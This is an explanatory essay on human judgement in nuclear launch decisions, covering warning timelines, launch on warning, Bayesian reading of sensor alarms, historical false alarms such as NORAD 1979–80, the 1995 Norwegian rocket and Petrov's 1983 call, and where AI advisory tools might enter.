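# Reason and intuition in nuclear decisions, and what they mean for adding AI advice

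## Nuclear decisions and the limits of human reasoning

Nuclear decision-making covers how a state detects a possible nuclear attack, works out what is happening and chooses whether to use its own nuclear weapons. It involves many people, from the officer at a warning centre who decides whether to report a signal to the head of state who, a few minutes later, may have to decide whether to launch missiles in response. No two states have ever exchanged nuclear strikes, so these people learn their work from exercises and false alarms.

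Most of what outsiders know about nuclear decisions concerns the United States, where only the president can order nuclear use and needs nobody's agreement to do so. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, links, people and procedures that warn the president and carry orders to the forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites an estimate that NC3 includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

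### From sensor to launch crew

Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces the American nuclear decision chain for the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a large rocket's plume almost at once, and ground stations pass the data to three places: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack; Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's war room. Duty officers at NORAD and STRATCOM then report how confident they are that an attack is coming. They try to compare two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and ground radar, so that a fault in one isn't mistaken for a missile. Officials call this "dual phenomenology". However, the radars detect a long-range missile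 only about ten minutes after launch.

Most launches are not attacks, and the system handles them routinely. A White House note in the National Security Archive describes one Cold War evening when the Soviet Union launched two missiles from the Kuril Islands. The projected path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. NORAD and the Pentagon convened a "threat assessment conference" and ended it five minutes later, once it was clear both missiles were coming down in Kamchatka, on Soviet soil.

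When the officers are more confident, increasingly senior people join the conference call, up to the president if necessary. In a massive surprise attack, the commanders would probably skip the intermediate steps. The head of STRATCOM describes the strike options, which are in a "black book" inside the briefcase that a military aide always carries near the president. To give an order, the president reads out a code that proves his identity. The Pentagon turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, and the launch crews compare its codes with codes in their own safes.

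Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. Any two crews can launch all 50, so three crews could refuse without preventing the launch. Land-based missiles can leave their silos two minutes after the order arrives, submarines need about fifteen minutes to launch theirs, and nobody can recall a missile in flight.

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a timeline for the launch decision in a hypothetical Russian attack with land-based missiles. Blair was a former missile launch officer.

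| Minutes after launch | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites | Infrared sensors detect the plume |
| 4 | Warning teams | Officers report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4–9 | Command centres | Staff notify the president and dial in advisers |
| 9–10 | Head of STRATCOM | The commander briefs the president and recommends a response |
| 10–17 | President | The president deliberates; radars confirm the attack by minute 15 |
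| 17–20 | President and Pentagon | The president chooses and proves his identity; the Pentagon sends the order |
| 20–27 | Launch crews | Crews check the message and fire the land-based missiles |
| 27–30 | | Russian warheads begin to explode |

Other estimates of the president's share are shorter or vaguer. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) reports that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows "at best 2-3 minutes". Ronald Reagan wrote of six minutes. The estimates seem to differ because they allow different amounts of time for checking the warning and getting the missiles out of their silos. All of them assume a flight of about 30 minutes from Russian territory. A missile from a submarine near the American coast might take half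 that, and on Blair's timetable it would land while the president was still deliberating.

Russia's arrangements are less clear. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each hold a nuclear briefcase. In *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*, written for the London institute Chatham House, Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues (2022) report that scholars disagree on whether one briefcase is enough to issue an order. They also write that there were eight to fifteen minutes for all the checks during the Soviet false alarm of 1983, which the duty officer Stanislav Petrov judged correctly.

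### Launch on warning

The time to decide is this short because of one option, launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. Silos do not move, and an enemy knows where they are, so a president who waits may lose the missiles inside them. Some writers use "launch under attack" for a policy that requires more evidence before firing, while others, including Lewis, use it to mean much the same as launch on warning. The National Security Archive (2019) notes that the Minuteman missiles, the American land-based force, kept their alert status after the Cold War ended.

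Critics say the option pushes a leader towards launching. William Perry, a former US defense secretary, and Tom Collina wrote that it could force a president "into a dangerous corner", and there have been several false warnings that a hasty president might have acted on. According to a Congressional Research Service summary, defenders reply that a president can always wait. Submarines would probably survive a first strike and could retaliate later, and no sensible adviser would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. They say that having both a prompt and a delayed option strengthens deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate.

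Both sides agree that the president is free to wait, but they disagree about whether a frightened person with a few minutes left would do so. Facts about missiles cannot settle that disagreement.

### Two levels, two speeds

The people in this chain fall into two levels. At the operational level, officers and analysts detect, check and report events. At the strategic level, heads of state and their senior advisers choose a response. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre, divides any American nuclear decision into assessing the situation, developing and weighing courses of action, and directing the force. The duty officer works on the first, the president on the second, and the launch crew on the last.

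A duty officer at the operational level has to judge whether missiles are coming, a question with a right answer that everyone will know within the hour. A president deciding at the strategic level how to respond has no such answer to find, and may never learn whether another choice would have gone better. Officers also shape what the president gets to decide because, as Unal and colleagues point out, those who read the data can report an event up the chain of command or stop it at their level.

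Speed matters as much as level. The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes between the military waking the president and the president waking the military. The table above describes the first case. When the president wakes the military, there may be no incoming missile, and the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* describes a process that can be long, with extensive planning and regular briefings. Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that a president would most likely raise nuclear use during a crisis with a nuclear-armed adversary or a regional war that had grown beyond anyone's expectations. There would then be time to question the order, have lawyers review it, and ask planners for a small strike that is not in the book.

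Warning teams are more likely to alert the president if the country is already in a crisis, so weeks of tension may influence a decision made in minutes.

### The rational actor

Theories of deterrence need an account of how the people in this chain will choose, and the usual one is the rational-actor model. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a report from the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, gives the standard version. A rational person compares the available options and takes the one with the highest expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by its worth to that person and adding the results. The person's preferences must also be consistent, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.

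Suppose a leader receives a warning and can either launch now or wait. The numbers below are invented, and more negative numbers mean worse outcomes.

| | The attack is real | The alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | −90 | −100 |
| Wait | −100 | 0 |

Launching on a false alarm starts a needless nuclear war. Waiting during a real attack is slightly worse than launching, because the attack destroys some of the silos. If the leader thinks there is a 10% chance that the attack is real, launching has an expected value of 0.1 × (−90) + 0.9 × (−100) = −99. Waiting has an expected value of 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10, so the leader should wait. Launching is better only if the chance of a real attack is above about 91%.

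A second leader who dreads losing the silos might score waiting during a real attack at −200. With the other values unchanged, the threshold drops to about 48%. At a 60% chance of attack, the first leader waits and the second launches, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. The values and the probability are both inputs to the model, and in a real alert somebody has to supply the probability within minutes.

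Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, doubted that people decide like this. In *Models of Man* (1957) he proposed bounded rationality, the idea that people have limited time, information and computing power, so they search only until they find an option that is good enough. He called this "satisficing". The black book looks designed for it. After Jimmy Carter complained that the original war plans were too dense for a quick decision, planners cut them down to a short list that a former military aide compared to a "Denny's breakfast menu". A president with six minutes will probably not compare every option. He may take the first acceptable one, which gives whoever writes the list a good deal of power over the decision.

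Simon's satisficer knows what he wants, but later experiments raised the harder problem that people may not. The National Academies describe research in which people seemed to construct their preferences while deciding, influenced by details such as wording. For example, an option with a 90% chance of success appeals more than the same option with a 10% chance of failure. Preferences are likely to be least stable where people have no experience to learn from, and nuclear war is among the clearest cases. A theory of deterrence that relies on an adversary's fixed preferences may be relying on preferences that do not exist until the crisis comes.

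### Intuition, bias and noise

When people do not calculate, they often rely on intuition, a judgement that arrives quickly and without reasoning they can report. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the idea of two modes of thought: System 1, which is fast, automatic and effortless, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate and tiring. *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a National Academies guide for decision-makers, calls the mental shortcuts of System 1 heuristics. Firefighters use them when acting fast matters more than acting perfectly. Heuristics work well for people with long experience of the kind of case they face, but mislead when the case is new or more complex than it looks.

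Two sorts of error can follow. Bias is error that leans the same way across many judgements, and noise is unwanted scatter among judgements of the same case. If ten duty officers look at the same ambiguous screen, where the evidence supports a 10% chance of attack, and all say something near 40%, they share a bias. If their answers run from 1% to 60%, the group is noisy, and the outcome of a real alert would depend on who happened to be on shift. Averaging the ten answers reduces the noise but not the bias. Unal and colleagues suggest that nuclear organisations are vulnerable to both. They cite when an officer should alert superiors to a problem as an example of a noisy question.

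Psychologists dispute the two-system picture. Kahneman built his version around judgement under uncertainty. Jonathan Haidt, who studies moral judgement, argues that people usually judge by intuition and then reason to justify the result. Joshua Greene describes the two modes as a trade-off between efficiency and flexibility, and thinks people need both. The features that define each system do not always occur together either. The National Academies note, for example, that rational thinking can be intuitive and quick. "Fast" and "slow" are best read as labels for ways of thinking rather than for separate parts of the brain, and slow thinking can still be wrong.

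### The Chatham House argument

Unal and colleagues apply this psychology to nuclear policy. They argue that governments have based their nuclear policies, especially deterrence, on the assumption that decisions will be rational, but that people in a crisis fall back on shortcuts and gut feeling. They write that handling such decisions well takes "a balance between reason, logic, cognition and intuition".

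The paper never formally defines reason, intuition, logic or cognition, so readers have to infer their meanings from context. The authors assign reason to the "cognitive brain" and intuition to the "emotional brain". They also use intuition to mean knowledge that people have but can't state exactly. They associate logic with analysis and System 2. They use cognition most loosely, applying it both to biases and to a British official's recognition, from past patterns, that a Soviet alert in 1983 was unusual. It seems to mean mental processing in general, which would include the other three.

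So the list does not name four separate faculties that someone could weigh against each other. The split between a cognitive and an emotional brain is also shaky, because by the paper's own account experts' intuitions tend to be better because experts recognise cues and patterns, which is hardly an emotional skill. Emotion is also not simply a source of error. The National Academies cite a review of war games that the RAND Corporation ran in the 1950s. It found that games in detached, quantitative language were more likely to end in nuclear use than games with emotional realism and ethical argument.

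The narrower claim, that nuclear crises involve more than calculation, has better support. Reagan often mentioned his gut feeling in his diaries, and Petrov also cited a gut feeling in explaining his 1983 decision. But these are self-reports, and the paper relies on three historical cases, with no experiment. The paper acknowledges that the specific contribution of intuition "has not been studied in detail in the nuclear literature thus far". It also warns that a gut feeling can be wrong, but "balance" is no guide to when a duty officer or a president should trust one, which probably depends on the task.

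### Where AI advice could enter

An AI advisory system is software that helps with one of these tasks and leaves the decision to a person. Some systems would classify signals, for example by distinguishing missile plumes from other heat sources. Others would combine intelligence reports into a single picture, predict what an adversary will do next, or propose responses for a leader to choose from. Signal classifiers would mostly be used at the operational level, and tools that propose responses at the strategic level. According to the Congressional Research Service, General Anthony Cotton said as head of STRATCOM that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human "in the loop".

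## Judging whether a warning of attack is real

When missiles appear on a duty officer's screen, the officer has to judge how likely they are to be real. Knowing that the sensor almost never misses a missile is not enough, because the answer also depends on how often the equipment shows missiles that are not there and how likely an attack was before the warning (the base rate). Bayes' rule combines these three probabilities to give the probability that the missiles are real.

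### Bayes' rule

Let A mean that an attack is under way and W that the sensor gives a warning. P(A | W) is the probability of an attack given a warning, and P(W | A) is the probability of a warning given an attack. There are two ways to calculate the probability of having both, and they must agree:

P(W) × P(A | W) = P(A) × P(W | A)

The same goes for a warning without an attack:

P(W) × P(no A | W) = P(no A) × P(W | no A)

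Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P(W) and leaves the rule in its odds form:

P(A | W) / P(no A | W) = (P(A) / P(no A)) × (P(W | A) / P(W | no A))

The odds of an attack after a warning equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is how many times more likely the sensor is to give a warning when there is an attack than when there is none.

The numbers in this example are invented. The chance of an attack in a given hour is 1 in 10 million in peacetime and 1 in 1,000 in a severe crisis. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 hours, or about once every fourteen months. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is therefore 0.99 / 0.0001 = 9,900.

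In peacetime, an alarm raises the odds of a real attack from 1 in 10 million to 9,900 in 10 million, a chance of about 0.1%. In the crisis, the odds start at 1 to 999, and the same alarm from the same sensor raises them to about 9.9 to 1, a chance of 91%.

Counting hours gives the same result. Ten million peacetime hours, more than 1,100 years, would contain about one attack and 1,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in a thousand would be real. Someone who hears only that the sensor catches 99% of attacks may conclude that an alarm is 99% likely to be real. This mistake, called base-rate neglect, comes from confusing the chance of an alarm given an attack with the chance of an attack given an alarm. Wording also affects how people judge a risk. The National Academies report that people tend to find "1 in 100" more threatening than "1%", because the first makes them picture the harmful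 event.

Moving from peacetime to the crisis multiplies the odds of an attack by about 10,000, slightly more than the alarm does. So a belief that tension is rising can do more than the sensor to make an alarm credible, and that belief is much harder to check. The crisis figure used here is deliberately high, since it implies about a 15% chance of attack over a week. If the true figure were 1 in 100,000 an hour, the same alarm would leave the chance of attack at about 9%. Two officers who agree about the sensor could differ that widely in their estimates because they interpret the news differently.

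If a crisis really has made an attack more likely, an officer is right to take an alarm more seriously. But the fear of an attack may be mistaken. Unal and colleagues argue that Soviet leaders had feared an unprovoked American attack for some time before Petrov's alarm in 1983, and that this fear made the warning more credible than it would have been in calmer years.

### A second sensor

The officer can wait for a second sensor. Suppose it also detects 99% of attacks, works independently of the first, and repeats only 1% of the first sensor's false alarms. Its agreement multiplies the odds that the warning is real by 0.99 / 0.01 = 99, which raises the peacetime probability from 0.1% to about 9%. If the sensors instead share a fault, such as one in a common processor, and the second repeats half of the first's false alarms, its agreement multiplies the odds by only 0.99 / 0.5, or about 2,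 and the probability rises to 0.2%.

| Evidence | Chance of attack in peacetime | Chance of attack in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor gives an alarm | 0.1% | 91% |
| An independent sensor agrees | 9% | 99.9% |
| A sensor with a shared fault agrees | 0.2% | 95% |
| An independent sensor shows nothing | 0.001% | 9% |

The bottom row matters most for stopping a false alarm. In the crisis, if an independent sensor detects nothing, the chance of attack falls from 91% to 9%, though few presidents would dismiss a 9% chance of attack.

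An AI classifier that reads the same feed as the original sensor cannot independently confirm its warning. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests that AI could check a suspected launch by comparing its infrared signature with those of known missiles. Such software, like the programs that filter out false missile tracks, might make the satellite's alarms more reliable. In the example, cutting false alarms tenfold would raise the peacetime probability that an alarm is real from 0.1% to about 1%. But if sunlight on a cloud has fooled the satellite, the classifier is analyzing the same misleading data, and an officer who counts its agreement as independent confirmation will be far too confident. Agahi also proposes combining AI analysis with data from other sensors, which would provide independent evidence.

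### The NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon's war room and its backup site in Maryland all showed a massive Soviet attack. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that crews in the Minuteman launch centres received a preliminary warning. At least ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. The screens matched because they were all showing the output of one computer system at NORAD, which had sent a simulated attack to the live displays.

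White House and Pentagon memos in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), including a report to President Carter, explain how officers discovered that a warning of attack was false. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have tracked them were working normally and had detected nothing, and the satellites had detected no launches. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, received some of the sensor data directly and noticed the mismatch within a minute. Officials judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

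The cause is less certain than most retellings suggest. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and Forden also blames a tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that version a distortion, because technicians were using the attack software to test NORAD's new computers when it somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander wrote in a letter, published by the Archive, that investigators had been unable to reproduce the fault after four months. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The Air Force then set up a separate test site, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

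Seven months after the first alarm, a fault in the communications between NORAD and the other command posts caused another false alarm. To check that the lines were open, NORAD continuously sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip failed and began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the false alert in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, adds a timeline. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, where staff could see no attack. Within two minutes SAC had sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Six minutes after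 the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly all landed. The emergency conference ended twenty minutes later.

Hart and Goldwater report that officers at every command post recognised the error within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. NORAD's own screen had stayed clear because its data arrived by another route.

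The fault returned on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Hart and Goldwater write that NORAD was deliberately trying to reproduce the error, while Brown told Carter that a software patch should have caught it. Afterwards NORAD changed the format of its test messages and installed its first display of what it was sending to everyone else. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the bombers.

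These cases show that an AI tool's usefulness depends heavily on where in the warning system it gets its data. A classifier given NORAD's messages in 1979 would probably have confirmed the attack, since the data came from software written to simulate one. In 1980 it might have flagged the random numbers as a malfunction, another use Agahi proposes, but the officers recognised the malfunction themselves. In both years the useful check was sensor data that reached the people making the judgement by a separate path.

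Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because trained people had evaluated the bad data correctly. But Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same alarms could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or serious political tension. The arithmetic supports his argument, because the officers made the right call when almost any alarm was likely to be false, and that is weak evidence of how they would do in a crisis.

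### The Norwegian rocket

In 1995 Russian radar detected a real object, but it was a research rocket. On 25 January, Norwegian and American scientists had launched the four-stage Black Brant XII from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes how officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in north-western Russia saw a flight that resembled that of a Trident II, an American submarine-launched missile. Even a lone missile could be a threat. According to Forden, the path looked like one that a Trident might take to explode high in the atmosphere and blind Russia's radars.

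Norway had given notice in December that it would launch the rocket, and Russian officials soon confirmed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Missile Attack' on Russia Was Just a Science Probe* (1995). It is still unclear why the warning crew was surprised. Unal and colleagues write that nobody knows whether the notice reached the relevant authorities, though the usual story is that it got lost in the Russian bureaucracy. A Russian newspaper account collected in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) adds that the notice gave a place but no exact time, because the launch depended on the weather. Officials may also have received the notice and missed its importance. The Los Angeles Times reported that Andøya had sent up 607 research rockets, and this was the largest.

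The rocket's course showed that it was not attacking Russia. It never came within 185 miles of the Russian border, and an officer from the warning system later said that it was heading for Spitsbergen, in the Arctic. Forden argues that Russia's satellites must also have shown that no large attack was coming from the American missile fields. He infers this from the satellites' coverage at the time, which does not show what anyone in Moscow looked at.

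People disagree far more about how close Russia came to launching. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". The day after the alarm, President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the alarm reached the briefcase automatically but ended within minutes, and reportedly never got to the missile crews.

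Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, seems to have become more sceptical. Ten years after the launch, in PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, he wrote that the alarm had apparently gone all the way up the chain of command. In 2020 he told Russia Matters that it was "highly unlikely" to have reached Yeltsin, and that the briefcase scene may have been staged the next day. He rated the incident's danger at 3 out of 10. He thinks the Russian system is not designed to respond to a single missile, and that its standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil.

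Yeltsin had reasons to exaggerate. The newspaper Kommersant suggested at the time that he wanted to remind the West of Russia's nuclear power while the war in Chechnya was damaging the army's reputation. But Podvig relies partly on unnamed insiders, and Russia has never officially disclosed the details. There is good evidence that the rocket set off a short alarm, but little evidence that Yeltsin came near to ordering a launch.

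The timing also helped. Unal and colleagues note that relations between the United States and Russia were fairly friendly in 1995, and that the two countries had agreed a year earlier to stop aiming missiles at each other. An officer who already thought an attack unlikely could reasonably keep watching the radar.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

Engineers could prevent most false alarms by making the system less sensitive, but then it would miss more real launches. Hart and Goldwater call the balance "a continuing problem". In 1979, officers held 1,544 routine conferences about signals and sensor changes that were not threatening, and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980, they held 2,159 of the first kind and 69 of the second. Only four events in those eighteen months led to a threat assessment conference, the next level up.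 In one of them, in October 1979, a radar reported a submarine-launched missile about to land off Oregon, but the object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, noted that the radar had reported the missile "with high confidence".

In the invented example, making the sensor more sensitive also makes each alarm weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose engineers adjust the sensor to catch 99.9% of attacks instead of 99%, and false alarms rise to 1 hour in 1,000. The likelihood ratio falls from 9,900 to 999. In the crisis, an alarm now means a 50% chance of attack instead of 91%, and in peacetime officers get a false alarm about every six weeks.

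People who see frequent false alarms also learn to ignore the screen. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause "a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers who had just dismissed a burst of bad data could have handled a real attack that followed.

SAC set different thresholds for different actions. It started bomber engines on ambiguous data because the crews had only minutes to escape and could easily switch the engines off. Launching a missile is irreversible, so it should need much stronger evidence. This approach seems sensible, but the other side may see even a reversible precaution and react to it. After the 1980 alarms, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and raise their own, setting off a chain reaction. The National Security Archive records that an unnamed defence official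 could not rule it out and hoped that the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's.

Choosing the best threshold would require both error rates, and only one of them is easy to measure. Every hour without an attack adds data on how often false alarms occur. Nobody has a record of real nuclear attacks, so nobody knows how many the system would miss. Missile tests and conventional wars provide a little evidence. Forden writes that American satellites detected every Scud missile that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War, but Iraq was not trying to destroy the warning system at the same time. Hart and Goldwater expected that Soviet submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the ground-based sensors and command posts early in an attack. Nobody has therefore measured the real equivalent of the 99% in the example, and engineers have to estimate it partly from simulated attacks, like the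 one that reached NORAD's screens in 1979.

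## Judging when an officer's intuition can be trusted

The officers who dismissed the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 could check their screens against direct sensor data. An officer without such data, or without time to compare it, may have little more than an impression that something is wrong. Psychologists have studied when such impressions can be trusted, mostly in people like firefighters, nurses and clinicians. For years, two groups of researchers seemed to disagree about this.

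### Two research traditions

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how experienced fire commanders make decisions. Commanders have no time to draw up a list of options, so the researchers expected them to compare just two, but the commanders usually thought of only one. Kahneman and Klein (2009) explain in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that a commander recognises the fire as similar to earlier ones, which brings a plausible action to mind. The commander then imagines carrying it out. If it seems to work, the crew does it. If it has a flaw, the commander changes it or moves on to the next idea. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision. The commander recognises the pattern intuitively but tests the action deliberately.

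Experts often cannot say what they have recognised. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and found a set of cues, some new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. So a hunch that an expert cannot explain may still rest on good evidence.

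Daniel Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky looked for errors in intuitive judgment instead. In the 1950s Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He later called this the "illusion of validity". It fitted the findings of the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose work he had read. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinicians, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only part of the clinicians' information and were more accurate in almost every case.

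A 1970 experiment by Lewis Goldberg helps to explain why. He asked 29 clinicians to diagnose 861 patients from personality tests, and built a formula to imitate each clinician. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula weighed the test scores as its clinician did, but the same way every time, so the improvement came from removing noise.

### Where intuition becomes a skill

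Kahneman and Klein set out to map their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. Both accept Herbert Simon's definition of skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up a memory that supplies the answer. This can work only if the environment is regular enough for the cues to be meaningful and the person has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

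A neonatal nurse meets both conditions, because sick infants show signs and she learns from the blood test whether she was right. Long-range political forecasting doesn't meet the first. In Philip Tetlock's study, experts forecast political events no better than people who just read newspapers. Feedback can also be misleading, in what the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls "wicked" environments. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

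Kahneman and Klein write that intuitions from real skill feel the same as intuitions from a crude shortcut, so a person cannot tell by feel which kind they are having. Confidence depends heavily on how well the evidence fits together, so people become too sure when the evidence is flimsy but repetitive. Five alarms in a row from one satellite would be evidence of this kind.

Missile warning meets the conditions only in part. Officers see many recurring faults and odd natural signals. According to *Key points from The Dead Hand*, an online summary of David Hoffman's history of the arms race, Soviet computers flagged many possible launches every day for operators to inspect. Feedback on false alarms is also quick, since everyone knows within about half an hour that nothing has landed. An officer could well develop a reliable feel for familiar faults.

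Test launches show officers what a missile looks like, and exercises show them what planners think an attack would look like, but no officer has ever felt that an alarm was real and been right. Because every alarm so far has been false, an officer who dismissed them all without looking would have a perfect record, and would probably grow more confident each year. This makes missile warning a rather wicked learning environment in Hogarth's sense.

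The job also combines different skills. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of professions that found expertise among photo interpreters but not among intelligence analysts. A warning officer does some of both kinds of work, so the same person might be very good at recognizing a faulty sensor but no better than a newspaper reader at judging whether Washington has decided to attack.

### Petrov's decision

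Stanislav Petrov was a lieutenant colonel and software engineer. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, who spent most of his time adjusting the software of Oko, the Soviet early-warning satellite network. He also worked regular 12-hour shifts at its command centre outside Moscow. According to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), the military formally accepted Oko for service in December 1982, nine months before the alarm.

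Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off and a red screen showed the word "launch". Thirty years later, in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, Petrov recalled that he sat staring at the screen for a few seconds. The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A minute later it reported a second launch, then a third, fourth and fifth, and the message changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

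The crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. Operators also looked at the images from the satellites' sensors themselves and saw no missiles. Radar operators told Petrov that they had detected none either, but his instructions were to rely on the computer. He telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He said he realised twenty-three minutes later that nothing had happened.

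The silence of the radars was probably not strong evidence that the alarm was false. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) write in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that Soviet radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning, and that the satellites were meant to extend this to perhaps 30. On those figures, the radars would have shown nothing for the first 15 minutes of a real attack. When Peace Magazine reprinted the article as *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001), it added, from a Washington Post interview, that Petrov made up his mind less than five minutes after the alert began. The radars would have been blank at that point even if missiles were coming.

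| What Petrov had | What it pointed to | How much it could tell him |
|---|---|---|
| Five launches, reliability "highest" | Attack | Less than it seemed to, because all five came from one satellite and one program |
| No fault in the equipment | Attack | A little, since the crew could only test for faults they knew about |
| No missiles in the visual picture | False alarm | Probably the best sensor evidence he had |
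| No missiles on radar | False alarm | Almost nothing so early |
| Only five missiles | False alarm | A lot, if he was right about American plans |
| A satellite system nine months old | False alarm | It weakened the alarm but was no evidence of peace |

Most of this is reasoning that anyone can state and check. Petrov's superiors had briefed him many times that an American attack would be massive, and he concluded that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. He also thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, even in a tense year.

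Petrov told the BBC that he could not move and felt as if he were "sitting on a hot frying pan". He told the Washington Post about "a funny feeling in my gut". The first feeling was fear, which he would have felt in a real attack too. The second may have reflected his expertise. Petrov said the alert bothered him because it was so strong and clear. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he wasn't sure that one could pass them all in those circumstances. He was an engineer who had spent months working on that software, and a perfect result may have looked wrong to him. Kahneman and Klein count the ability to notice that a situation is abnormal as a mark of real expertise, and this is the closest thing to it in Petrov's account.

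Unal and colleagues give intuition a bigger role. They think Petrov probably made a definite choice without being aware of it, and quote Kahneman's view that System 1 does not keep track of doubt. This fits badly with Petrov's own account that he was never completely sure the alarm was false. In 2013 he put the odds at 50-50. If Kahneman is right that doubt belongs to System 2, Petrov was using System 2.

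Petrov may have given the 50-50 figure only to mean that he had been very unsure. But if he really thought at the time that there was an even chance of attack, he told headquarters something much firmer than he believed. That would have been a poor way to report uncertainty, even though the outcome was good, because a general would dismiss a report of a malfunction but probably not a report of even odds.

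### Doubts about the story

Nearly all the detail comes from Petrov, and Podvig describes documentary evidence on Soviet accidents as "virtually nonexistent". Petrov kept quiet for ten years, and his former commander, Yuri Votintsev, made the incident public in the early 1990s. Retellings sometimes contradict each other or themselves. The BBC's article opens with Petrov deciding not to report the launches to his superiors, but later describes him telephoning to report a malfunction. Petrov's explanation of his decision may also be inaccurate. Kahneman and Klein warn that researchers cannot expect people to explain accurately why they made a decision, which is why Klein's colleagues questioned the nurses so carefully about particular incidents.

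The other doubt is whether so much depended on Petrov. Podvig thinks the computer automatically sent the first alarm all the way up to the General Staff, and that Petrov's assessment followed it. There were two more command centres between his own and the General Staff, which received alarms fairly regularly. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East, showing off his equipment to a visiting party official, simulated a Chinese missile attack without telling anyone. That alarm also reached the General Staff. The command centre of the early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

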